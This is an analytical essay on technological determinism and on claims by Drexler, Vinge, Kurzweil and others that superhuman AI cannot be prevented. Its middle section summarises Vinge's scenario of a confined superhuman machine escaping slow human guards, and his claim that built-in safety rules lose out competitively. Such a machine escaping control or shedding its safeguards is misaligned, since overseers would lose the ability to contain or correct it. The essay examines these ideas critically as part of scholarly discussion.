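# Technological Determinism in Accelerating-Returns Arguments and Its Effect on AI Strategy

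## Technological determinism and the argument from exponential trends

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it rather than directing it. The idea is older than computers, and most historians of technology reject it. From the 1980s on, several writers who expected machines more intelligent than people combined a version of it with the observation that computing power was growing exponentially. They concluded that nobody could prevent such machines, and some of them advised building a benevolent one before someone else built a dangerous one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each held part of this view, though not all the same part.

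### What scholars mean by technological determinism

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) divides this claim into two questions an economist could work on: whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society.

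Robert Heilbroner argued that technologies develop in a roughly fixed order. In his view, a society cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence, which he admitted were suggestive: inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps from what came before, and many scientists would be willing to predict the general capabilities of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. He thought the order arises because a new technology requires both the knowledge to design it and the industry to build it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy, and many centuries later Watt and Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Useful steam power had to wait for accurate casting, a machine-tool industry,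 specialised suppliers and the capital to pay for them.

The later AI arguments tend to drop two limits he placed on this claim. The first is that the order is fixed only for societies that want to develop the technology in question. He also wrote that a predictable order does not mean anyone can "lay down future timetables of technical discovery", but an exponential trend seems to supply such a timetable.

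Heilbroner was more cautious about whether machines shape society. He thought a technology requires a certain workforce and kind of supervision, so the computer would surely bring "the technician and the bureaucrat". He could not say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar, since the Soviet Union and the United States ran on similar machines. He also thought society influences the direction of invention. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then in England, but the system failed for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guilds. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) cites the usual contrast between hard determinism, which makes technology a sufficient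 or necessary condition of social change, and soft determinism, which makes it one important factor among others.

Heilbroner's last point is most at odds with what came later. He held that technology looks autonomous in a particular historical period, when markets and science have released technical change but the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. On this account, technical change feels inevitable partly because those institutions are weak, and the feeling would fade if they grew stronger.

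The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of "technological determinism". In the normative sense, standards such as efficiency and productivity become detached from political and ethical judgement and decide matters by themselves. In the nomological sense, technology causes social change in a law-like way. In the sense of unintended consequences, technologies have effects that their makers did not foresee. Bimber's essay appeared in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), which also reprinted Heilbroner. According to The Frailest Thing's review of the volume, Bimber defined "technological" and "determinism" so strictly that only the nomological sense qualified, with Heilbroner as its representative, and then found that kind of theory of history implausible. Excluding the other two senses makes sense, because people who let efficiency settle a question are still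 making a choice, and an effect that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable.

Both the nomological and the normative sense of technological determinism appear in arguments about AI, often in the same paragraph. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so grows exponentially, has the form of a law of history. The pressure on a company to ship a product because its competitors will is closer to the normative sense, and its force depends on whether the company accepts the competitive standard.

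Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, distinguished four kinds of determinism in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). They include a descriptive kind, which portrays technology as developing independently of social forces, and a justificatory kind, which people use to defend decisions. Leonardi and Jackson documented the justificatory kind in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (2004). They found that leaders of high-tech organisations justified managerial decisions to the public by saying that technology was inevitable, instead of taking ownership of those decisions. People may sincerely believe that technology is autonomous even if it is not, and the claim may be true even when they use it as an excuse. Showing that a speaker benefits from the claim therefore does not refute it.

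Tudge and Schmitt (2026) say in *Acting Upon Us* that science and technology studies has conclusively rejected technological determinism, but the idea remains common outside universities. The political theorist Langdon Winner observed around 2001 that while scholars were discrediting determinism, people nearly everywhere else believed they had to scramble to catch up with developments beyond anyone's deliberation. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), this is still true of AI, which virtually every influential American who speaks about it, including computer scientists, presents as at some level out of control.

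The scholarly rejection of determinism is less decisive against the AI argument than it may look. *technological inevitability* (2008), an entry on the blog Understanding Society, reconstructs the case for inevitability as the claim that some opportunist will take up any technology that offers a gain. It responds with examples of technologies that never reached full development, including the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. But Betamax lost to another video recorder, so homes got video anyway, and the water mill later spread in medieval Europe. These cases show that people can determine a technology's form and can leave it undeveloped for centuries. Neither is an example of people permanently preventing a capability, which is what someone worried about superhuman AI would most like to see.

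### Exponential growth, Moore's law and the Singularity

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, its size after t years is N₀ × 2^(t/T). Growing by a factor of F takes T × log₂ F years, and this formula accounts for much of the confidence of people who forecast from such trends. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so if computers must become a thousand times more powerful to match a brain, and their power doubles every two years, they will take about 20 years. If the estimate of the brain is too low by another factor of a thousand, the date moves by only 20 more years. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still predict the right half-century. An error in the doubling time matters more, because doubling T doubles the wait. The forecast also assumes that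 the growth will continue, which is hard to judge from early data because the early part of an S-shaped curve, which levels off at some limit, looks almost the same as an exponential.

Moore's law is the best-known case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the most profitable number of components on a silicon chip had doubled about every year since 1959, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. He later lengthened the interval, and the law is now usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Moore's Regula*, a handbook chapter on the law, says it described the industry's pace for almost half a century, far longer than Moore expected.

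Moore's observation was about what was profitable to make, and it held because firms kept spending money to sustain it. Mollick (2006) treats the law as a sequence of related laws that became a fixed fact in the industry through foreign competition, and as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A chip maker that expects its rivals to double transistor counts on schedule has to plan for the same schedule, and for years the industry published a shared roadmap of what it would need to do so. Planning from trends is older than the chip, and Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, traces it to the early 1950s, when the US Air Force, which needed decades to design and deliver an aircraft, began to extrapolate technical trends to decide what to fund. A trend can therefore be very regular and still depend on decisions, though a schedule that thousands of competing engineers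 believe in may be harder to stop than one that a single office imposes.

The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence. Designing computers is intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design a still better machine, and progress from then on is expected to outrun human understanding. Some authors use the word more loosely for any extremely rapid technological change, and the two usages are easy to confuse. An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. It is finite at every date and takes as long to double in 2040 as it did in 1970, so no point on it is special. The curve 1/(c − t) does have a singularity, because it goes to infinity as t approaches c. Predicting a Singularity from Moore's law therefore requires an additional premise about what happens when computers reach a certain level of computing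 power.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, with the premises that its proponents often leave unstated, the argument runs like this:

1. Trend. Computing power grows exponentially, and events do not deflect it.
2. Sufficiency. Enough computing power leads to superhuman AI.
3. Competition. Whoever abstains from building it leaves the work to someone else.
4. Futility. Restraint cannot change whether superhuman AI arrives, only who builds it.
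5. Strategy. The best course is to build the beneficial version first, and soon.

The trend step combines a historical record with a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. Kurzweil's main evidence is that computing kept improving through wars and depressions. But wars are not attempts to stop computing, and governments at war tend to buy more of it. Even if all his data are correct, the trend might not continue under a deliberate limit on chip production.

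In the sufficiency step, "leads to" could mean that enough computing power makes superhuman AI possible or that it produces superhuman AI. If computing power only makes it possible, somebody must still choose to write the software and run the machine. Hero's steam engine shows that a known possibility can go unused for a long time.

The competition step of the argument is a claim about other people, and it can be wrong even when careful people believe it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible atomic bomb and pointed to Germany's interest in uranium. The warning helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the weapon before Germany did. As Technology and Society notes, Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Nobody in Washington could have known that in 1939, and the competition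 step is generally hard to check because the evidence for it is usually in someone else's laboratory.

Two independent arguments conclude that trying to restrain AI development is futile. The first holds that the growth of computing power cannot be deflected and is enough to produce superhuman AI, whether or not countries compete. The second holds that rivals would overtake any country that stopped, even if progress were slow and erratic. Refuting Kurzweil's graphs would therefore leave the argument from competition intact. A person can also expect chips to keep improving and still reject futility, on the ground that a handful of firms and governments control the largest machines and could agree on how to use them.

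The strategy step relies most on outside assumptions: that the builder knows how to make the machine beneficial, that arriving first gives lasting control over what follows, and that hurrying doesn't make the work worse. A person could accept the argument through the claim of futility and still choose a different strategy. US Senator Bernie Sanders, in a video lecture of October 2025, treated AI as a force that will transform the country whatever its citizens think. He proposed adapting to it through a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and heavier taxes on the rich to fund public health care, neither of which requires being first to build anything. Another person might refuse to take part on moral grounds, as some people refuse to make weapons that others will certainly make.

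### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Much of the dispute turns on a single word. "Superhuman AI is inevitable" can mean that it will happen, that no single actor can stop it, or that all actors together could not stop it. (The political scientist Allan Dafoe drew finer distinctions in 2015.)

A technology can be likely to be built and still be preventable. Suppose ten organisations could build a certain machine, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so a forecaster should expect the machine. If one organisation renounces it for certain, the chance falls only to 61 per cent, and its directors may well feel that their sacrifice achieved little. If all ten renounce it, the chance is zero. With thirty organisations, the chance rises to 96 per cent and one renunciation lowers it by only about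 half a percentage point, but agreement among all thirty would still prevent the machine.

Real decisions are not independent. One firm's abstention may reassure its rivals or give them an opening, and a treaty would change many firms' decisions at once. An organisation that cannot prevent the machine may still delay it by several years, which could matter a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs time.

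The "someone else will" argument, as a laboratory's founders would use it to justify their own work, requires only that no single actor can stop the technology. Governments can act together, so advising them that restraint is pointless requires a stronger claim, either that all actors together could not stop the technology or that they will never agree to try. People often defend the first of these stronger claims with evidence for the second. The difficulty of reaching agreement is real evidence of what states will choose, but weak evidence of what they could do. As with the chip makers' schedule, the forecast that states will never agree can also help to make itself true, because a government that is sure the others will never sign has little reason to open talks.

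## Drexler and Vinge on why superhuman machines could not be prevented, 1986–1993

The earliest full arguments that nobody could prevent superhuman machines were based on competition between states and firms. Drexler argued this in 1986 about molecular machinery and AI together. Vinge argued it in 1993 about superhuman intelligence in particular, and he used the growth of computing power mainly to estimate when it would arrive.

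### Drexler's case for getting there first

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) expected molecular manufacturing, in which engineers would build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines he called assemblers. Some assemblers could copy themselves, so the first working one might become a vast number within days. The first state to develop them could design weapons in advance, then build them all as soon as an assembler worked. Such a state, he wrote, "could rapidly create a decisive military force". He expected AI to have similar effects, because automated engineering would speed up design and AI systems that could build better AI systems would bring an explosion of capability.

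Drexler was at least as worried about what a state might do to its own citizens. Governments have always needed people to make, move and grow things, but a government with assemblers and advanced AI would not. He thought a democracy in that position might still serve its people, while a totalitarian state might kill them because it would lose nothing by doing so. He concluded that "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead".

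Drexler saw no practical way to stop an oppressive state from taking the lead in molecular machinery by preventing everyone from developing it. Researchers in several fields were moving towards it for their own reasons, and the work would become cheaper for small laboratories as technology improved. If one nation banned or overregulated the research, people would do it in other countries or underground. He proposed that the democracies cooperate to develop the technology first.

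That strategy makes sense only if the winners can handle what they have built. Drexler thought they could, mainly because of redundancy. A bridge that needs five cables and has ten will fall only if six break on the same day, and independent teams can write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on the answer. He believed that such methods could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards". This reasoning depends on the parts failing independently, so a mistake shared by every team would defeat it.

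The 1986 strategy relied on cooperation among democracies, which was also far from certain. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991), in *Policy and Prospects*, described a possible future in which those same democracies race to develop molecular manufacturing. Japan leads, Europe watches Japanese progress with hostility, and the United States uses its resources and software expertise to catch up. All three start secret military programmes, and strategists who play out the possible wars are shaken by the results.

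Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland challenged the idea that a lead brings safety. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that self-replicating manufacturing would undo it, because roughly equal powers would feel pressure to rearm before their rivals did. He thought verified arms control was possible but would be fragile and require far more cooperation than states had yet managed. If he was right, a narrow lead is the most dangerous kind, and a state that tries to be first cannot be sure of a wide one.

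### Vinge on whether the Singularity can be avoided

Vinge presented *Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The paper (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. All but the biological route depend on better hardware. Vinge estimated from the steady improvement of hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence.

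Vinge then asked whether the Singularity could be avoided, and began with reasons it might never happen. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the practicality of machine minds. Vinge also described an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case those computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

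Vinge said that if the pessimists were right, the Singularity might never arrive, even though doubling every two years would close a ten-billion-fold gap in about 66 years. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. People would have very powerful machines and "an end of progress". Vinge thus conceded that the hardware curve would continue only if machines took over more and more of the job of designing machines.

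Vinge accepted that the Singularity might be impossible, but he argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

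Vinge relied on competition to argue that superhuman machines not only can be built but will be. Hero's steam engine remained a toy, but Vinge thought that every stage of automation brings an advantage, so somebody will always want the next one. He later described the Singularity as "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". Heilbroner had limited his fixed order of inventions to societies that want the technology, and Vinge in effect gave a reason why all of them would.

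Vinge rejected Drexler's proposal to confine a superhuman machine and examine its results before using them. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the guards, so the prisoner would have years to plan an escape. Drexler had used the same factor of a million to argue, more optimistically, that AI systems would have "more time for second thoughts" about the ethics of what they did. Neither argument settles much, since thinking speed does not determine what a mind wants to do with the extra time.

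The other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to work would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. This extends his argument about bans to safety measures, and it is a problem for anyone hoping to build a benevolent machine first, because a machine weakened by its rules will lose to a less careful rival unless its lead is large. But the argument rests on a guess about engineering. Buyers often prefer a product that does what they ask, so a company or an army may value a slightly weaker machine that obeys over an unreliable one. Later in the essay, Vinge allowed that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

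Vinge wrote that human beings start the process, as small things trigger an avalanche, and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though the right nudge may not be obvious. He suggested paying more attention to what he called intelligence amplification, meaning better networks, interfaces and teams of people and computers. He admitted that he could not show this to be safer, since it might create "a rather sinister elite". He did not advise hurrying. Drexler and Vinge agreed that prevention would fail, but only Drexler concluded from this that a particular group of countries should try to win.

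### Where the argument from competition is weakest

Vinge's argument requires that each step towards superhuman intelligence gives an advantage to whoever takes it. This is plausible for most of the steps, because a better chip or design program helps its owner whether or not it leads anywhere dangerous. The last step is different, because Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, that nobody could confine it, and that human extinction was one possible result. A general who believed this would see no military advantage in owning one.

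Vinge could reply that nobody will know which step is the last. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. Intelligence amplification makes the problem worse, because most people working on it do not see it as a step towards anything superhuman. If governments cannot see where the danger begins, each can believe that one more step is safe, and the competitive pressure continues until the end. This is the best defence of his position, but it depends on ignorance that might not last. A test that showed governments roughly where the danger began would weaken the argument considerably.

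Vinge's claim that a ban only hands the technology to someone else depends on the ban being incomplete. But he had just imagined all the world's governments in deadly fear, so "someone else" has to be a government that cheats or a private group that hides. His essay doesn't discuss inspections, treaties or what a secret project would need. Drexler at least identifies who the cheats would be, since he feared small underground laboratories. That fear fits Vinge's case less well, because three of Vinge's four routes depend on continued progress in hardware, and companies make advanced chips in large, expensive factories that are hard to hide. A forecast that relies more on the hardware trend therefore relies more on facilities that an inspector could find.

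Vinge mostly asserts that governments' fear would not be enough to prevent superhuman machines. His only reason is competitive advantage, and he does not compare its strength with the strength of the fear or cite a case in which states built a technology they believed would kill them. The effect of fear also depends on what governments fear. A government that fears its rival will get the machine first has a reason to hurry, while one that fears the machine itself has a reason to stop and to help others stop. Later writers on races expressed this difference as payoffs in a game. Vinge treats the advantage as fixed, but fear as deadly and widely shared as he supposes would change what counts as an advantage. His claim is more believable if only some governments are frightened, which describes most arms races but not the case he chose.

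### The discussion Hanson hosted in 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the singularity for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument continued for two weeks that September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in transforming humanity through technology. Vinge noticed that the commenters most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Few asked whether governments could agree to stop the development of such minds.

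Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, disputed the runaway growth itself. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular and that there is always such a term. He meant that nothing works perfectly, that power and support fail, and that any small group that shot ahead would still have to protect itself from "outraged humanity". Mathematically, the curve 1/(c − t) describes a quantity x that grows at the rate x². If a small resistance, say bx³, is subtracted from that rate, growth stops when x reaches 1/b, so x never becomes infinite. But the resistance has to increase faster with x than the growth term does. If it is only proportional to x, x² exceeds it once x is large enough, and the curve still goes to infinity.

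Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, thought Benford's point needed more evidence. In *Singularity* (Nielsen, 1998), he observed that a superintelligence might get around the resistance, that an interruption might be temporary, and that Benford had assumed a singularity would occur. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and disagreed only about the group that shot ahead, which he expected to have its own infrastructure before long. Benford's objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that superhuman AI will arrive, since growth could level off far above the human level. It does show that "runaway" is a claim about the size of the resisting forces, which Vinge had not estimated.

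Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued on the mailing list about how fast progress would be. Hal Finney suggested that computers might eventually have billions of times humanity's problem-solving power. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was the right measure, growth at the present rate would mean doubling about every two years, which did not sound like Vinge's sudden transformation. He also criticised Yudkowsky's illustration, in which human-equivalent computers double their speed in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware's doubling time, and he doubted that twice as many researchers would halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback and had not offered a technical argument.

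This dispute about speed affects the argument from competition. If progress after the breakthrough is explosive, the first state to succeed may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it, which gives every other state a strong reason to race. If Hanson is right that progress continues at roughly the old pace, arriving a year early is worth much less, and states have less to lose by waiting for one another. Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing and speed, and he thought the same of Drexler's opinions about nanotechnology.

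Vinge was by then less certain than his 1993 wording suggested. He described superhuman intelligence as "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued, and in a ranking of outcomes for the list he put "no Singularity" second, behind a very rapid takeoff. If the Singularity failed to happen, he thought software would be the most likely reason. In his replies, he proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint", in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, decades of doubling hardware power would then bring only steady gains. He said it would count against this outcome if engineers of very powerful systems turned from deterministic software engineering to non-deterministic methods closer to biology. Modern neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing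 out rule by rule, look a lot like what he described.

The novelist David Brin came closest to challenging the claim that nobody could choose to stop. One of his three scenarios was a retreat to a more traditional society that discourages "extravagant exploration". Vinge replied that such a world would probably have its ups and downs, including fallen civilisations, and that he found the prospect of ten thousand years of old software nearly as intimidating as anything else under discussion. He did not argue that competition ruled out such a retreat. A race worried him more. He imagined two states, each sure that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good, spying on each other until the contest came down to a few final hours in which both took very big chances. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

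Vinge was also suspicious of his own sympathies. Yudkowsky's comment had presented the Singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree with all of it. But he noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same pair of claims, whether or not they were true. Sometimes both claims are true, he added, and the only way to find out is to compare the scenarios with events as they unfold.

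## Kurzweil on computing progress through wars and depressions, 1999–2005

Ray Kurzweil relied on the growth of computing power far more than Vinge had. He claimed that the computing power a dollar could buy had risen exponentially since the US census of 1890, and that such a steady trend must have a deeper cause than chip makers' plans. By 2009 he was saying that two world wars and the Great Depression had not affected it. If that is right, it is hard to see how a government could slow computing down on purpose.

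### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, traced his idea of accelerating returns to his work as an inventor in the 1970s. He had concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving, to design products for the parts that would exist when he finished. By the mid-1990s he had turned this planning tool into a general claim. In *Turing's Prophecy*, he called Moore's law a corollary of a broader law about the quickening pace of technology, which he named after himself. He renamed it the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and explained it in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

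The law starts from feedback. Engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so each generation arrives sooner. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) gave the example of computers, which people first designed on paper and assembled by hand. By 2004, designers were using computer workstations that worked out many of the details. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, and the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil thought biological evolution had accelerated for similar reasons, and he regarded technology as its continuation.

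Improvement in any one computing method eventually levels off in an S-curve, and Kurzweil claimed that a new method takes over when the old one is nearly exhausted. He counted five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller without losing the vacuum. By then manufacturers were already using transistors in portable radios. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) said he was confident that the acceleration would outlive Moore's law.

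The physicist Theodore Modis objected in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that there are no exponentials, only S-curves. Kurzweil agreed about individual methods, so they disagreed about whether a whole series of S-curves must also level off. Kurzweil thought it would, but only when computation approached the limits of matter and energy, which he did not expect in this century. His account of how one method replaces another gives a more practical reason for doubt. He wrote that pressure builds as a method matures and that "research dollars are invested to create the next paradigm", which requires someone to spend that money before the old method fails.

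In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil turned the law into equations. V is the computing power a given sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the resources people devote to computation. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing people do, so dW/dt = c₂NV. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂NW. If N is constant, W and V both grow exponentially and double every ln 2/(c₁c₂N) years. Kurzweil assumed that N also grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks, and he called the result double exponential growth.

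Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers. It plots the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on a logarithmic scale. Growth at a constant exponential rate would make a straight line on this scale, but the trend curved upwards. Kurzweil wrote that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. These figures are rounded. The formula he fitted to the data gives doubling times of about 2.8 years in 1930, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, with speed per dollar rising by about fourteen orders of magnitude over the century.

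### How the wars and the Depression entered the argument

Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes some machines that came out of a war, among them a British code-breaking machine, but it doesn't use the world wars to test the law. He found it remarkable that the "intense human drama of innovation and competition" behind each point produced such a smooth curve. In 2004 he came closer to a claim about shocks, writing that even the large asteroids that have struck the Earth caused chaos for a time but ended up deepening the order that evolution created.

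The 2005 appendix mentions the Great Depression, but as part of a claim about the economy. Kurzweil wrote that recessions, including the Depression, amount to "a fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth, and that the economy afterwards "snaps back" to where it would have been without them. This fits the Depression fairly well, since US output had returned to its earlier path by about 1942, though with the help of enormous war spending. It fits the recession of 2007–2009 badly, because US output never returned to its earlier path. In his equations, a slump delays computing only briefly if the economy, and therefore N, fully recovers. If some of the loss is permanent, N stays lower and so does the rate of progress.

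Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum in an interview that he had plotted computers back to the 1890 census and found a smooth progression for 110 years (Spicer, 2009, *Ray Kurzweil Interview*). He said there was no evidence of any impact from the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War, only an "inexorable progression in the power of computers". The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson repeated the claim. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he described the pace of innovation as "exogenous to the economy", meaning that the economy doesn't determine it. He also told a Stanford audience that there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy" (Jurvetson, 2009, *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*).

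The chart of computing power per dollar in Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) begins in 1939, so it does not cover the First World War or most of the Depression.

### What a five-year halt would look like

Suppose that all progress in computing had stopped for five years in the 1930s and then resumed at its old pace. With a doubling time of three years, every later machine would have been weaker by a factor of 2^(5/3), or about 3.2. On a chart that spans fourteen orders of magnitude, that half an order of magnitude would lower the rest of the curve by less than 4 per cent of the chart's height. A ten-year halt would make later machines weaker by a factor of ten and lower the curve by about a fourteenth of the height.

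The machines don't lie exactly on the trend line, so a reader could miss a drop of half an order of magnitude. In the table behind the chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, ENIAC, a computer funded by the US Army that began work around the end of the Second World War, has several times less computing per dollar than Colossus, a British code-breaking computer of 1943. That gap between two machines three years apart is larger than the effect of the hypothetical halt.

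The Depression is even harder to see, because the table has no entries between an accounting machine of 1928 and a computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in 1939. Zuse's machine does about twelve times as much per dollar as the 1928 machine, which is almost exactly what a three-year doubling time predicts for eleven years. Kurzweil can fairly say that computing had not fallen behind by the end of the decade, but not that it advanced steadily, since the two points would look the same if progress had stopped for five years and then caught up. Jurvetson described each dot on his own version of the chart as the frontier of its day. If only frontier machines get a dot, a halt in progress leaves a gap rather than a dip, and readers see the line as continuing across it.

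A strategist would care a great deal about those five years. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. A delay too small to notice on Kurzweil's chart could be very useful to someone who needed time to write a treaty or work out how to control a dangerous machine.

The evidence for the later decades is better. At a doubling time of one year, a five-year halt would leave machines a factor of 32, or one and a half orders of magnitude, below the trend. The chart also has many more machines after 1950, so a complete halt in the 1970s or 1980s would probably show. None appears, despite several recessions in that period, so Kurzweil has good evidence for his claim that ordinary recessions did little to slow computing. But a chip maker has a strong reason to keep paying its engineers through a slump if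 it expects the slump to end and its rivals to have a new product ready when it does, and a law against building larger machines would remove that reason.

A trend can also survive every shock for decades and then stop. The top speed of aircraft rose from about 30 miles an hour in 1903 to 4,520 in 1967, doubling roughly every nine years through two world wars and the Depression. The 1967 record, which a US pilot set in the X-15 rocket plane, still stands for crewed, powered aircraft. The trend ended without a ban because faster aircraft were very expensive and very hot, and governments had missiles and satellites for most of the jobs such aircraft might do. Computing is less likely to stop this way, since almost everyone has a use for a better computer. But that is a point about demand, which nobody could have inferred from the smoothness of the early curve in either case.

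### What kept the trend going

The economist William Nordhaus studied the same history more carefully in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), comparing performance on standard tasks from hand calculation onward. He agreed with Kurzweil about the scale of the change, estimating that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing. But he also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster growth afterward.

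Kurzweil and Nordhaus describe the same bend in the curve, but Kurzweil sees a gradual steepening driven by constant feedback, while Nordhaus sees a break in the 1940s. Kurzweil's own table somewhat supports Nordhaus. Computing per dollar rises about a hundredfold between a 1941 Zuse computer and Colossus in 1943, an increase that would take about twenty years at a three-year doubling time. The comparison exaggerates the jump, since Colossus was built for one kind of problem and was not for sale. Still, the jump came from replacing relays with thousands of electronic valves, which the British government paid for because it was at war and wanted to read German messages.

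Governments kept funding computing during the Cold War. The US Air Force financed SAGE, a network of huge computers that tracked aircraft by radar, which gave IBM much work and experience in the 1950s. The government was also the first real market for the integrated circuit. John Tilton reported in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) that it bought essentially all the circuits US firms produced in 1962 and still bought more than a third in 1968, by which time the average price had fallen from $50 to under $3. Most of the data on which Moore's law was first based comes from these years, when missile and space programmes were buying chips that few private customers could yet afford.

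So the wars sped computing up, which is evidence against the view that computing follows its own course whatever governments do. But it shows only that governments can speed computing up, not that they can slow it down. Slowing it down would require many governments to hold back together, whereas a single government with a large budget can speed it up by itself.

A different explanation applies to the decades after 1965. The 2001 essay mentions the view of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is merely "a set of industry expectations and goals". This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Mollick described, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had extended the idea to technological trends in general in *Knowing Machines* (1996). He had found the same thing in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance, where missiles became more accurate because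 particular people in particular organisations wanted accuracy and worked to get it funded, not through a natural progression.

The chip industry's shared roadmap gave the belief an official form. The US semiconductor industry began publishing it in the early 1990s and made it international at the end of the decade. It listed what chip makers would need from equipment and materials suppliers, and in which year, up to fifteen years ahead, so that the suppliers could start work in time. In 2015 Intel's chief executive admitted that the company was taking closer to two and a half years than two to move to each new generation of chips, and the last edition of the roadmap came out in 2016.

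Kurzweil thought that a self-fulfilling prophecy was not enough to explain Moore's law. He pointed out that exponential growth in computing began before the integrated circuit was invented, and so before the industry could set targets for integrated circuits. He also found similar trends in magnetic storage, DNA sequencing and the number of computers on the internet, most of which had no roadmap. He saw Moore's law as one example of a much more general process.

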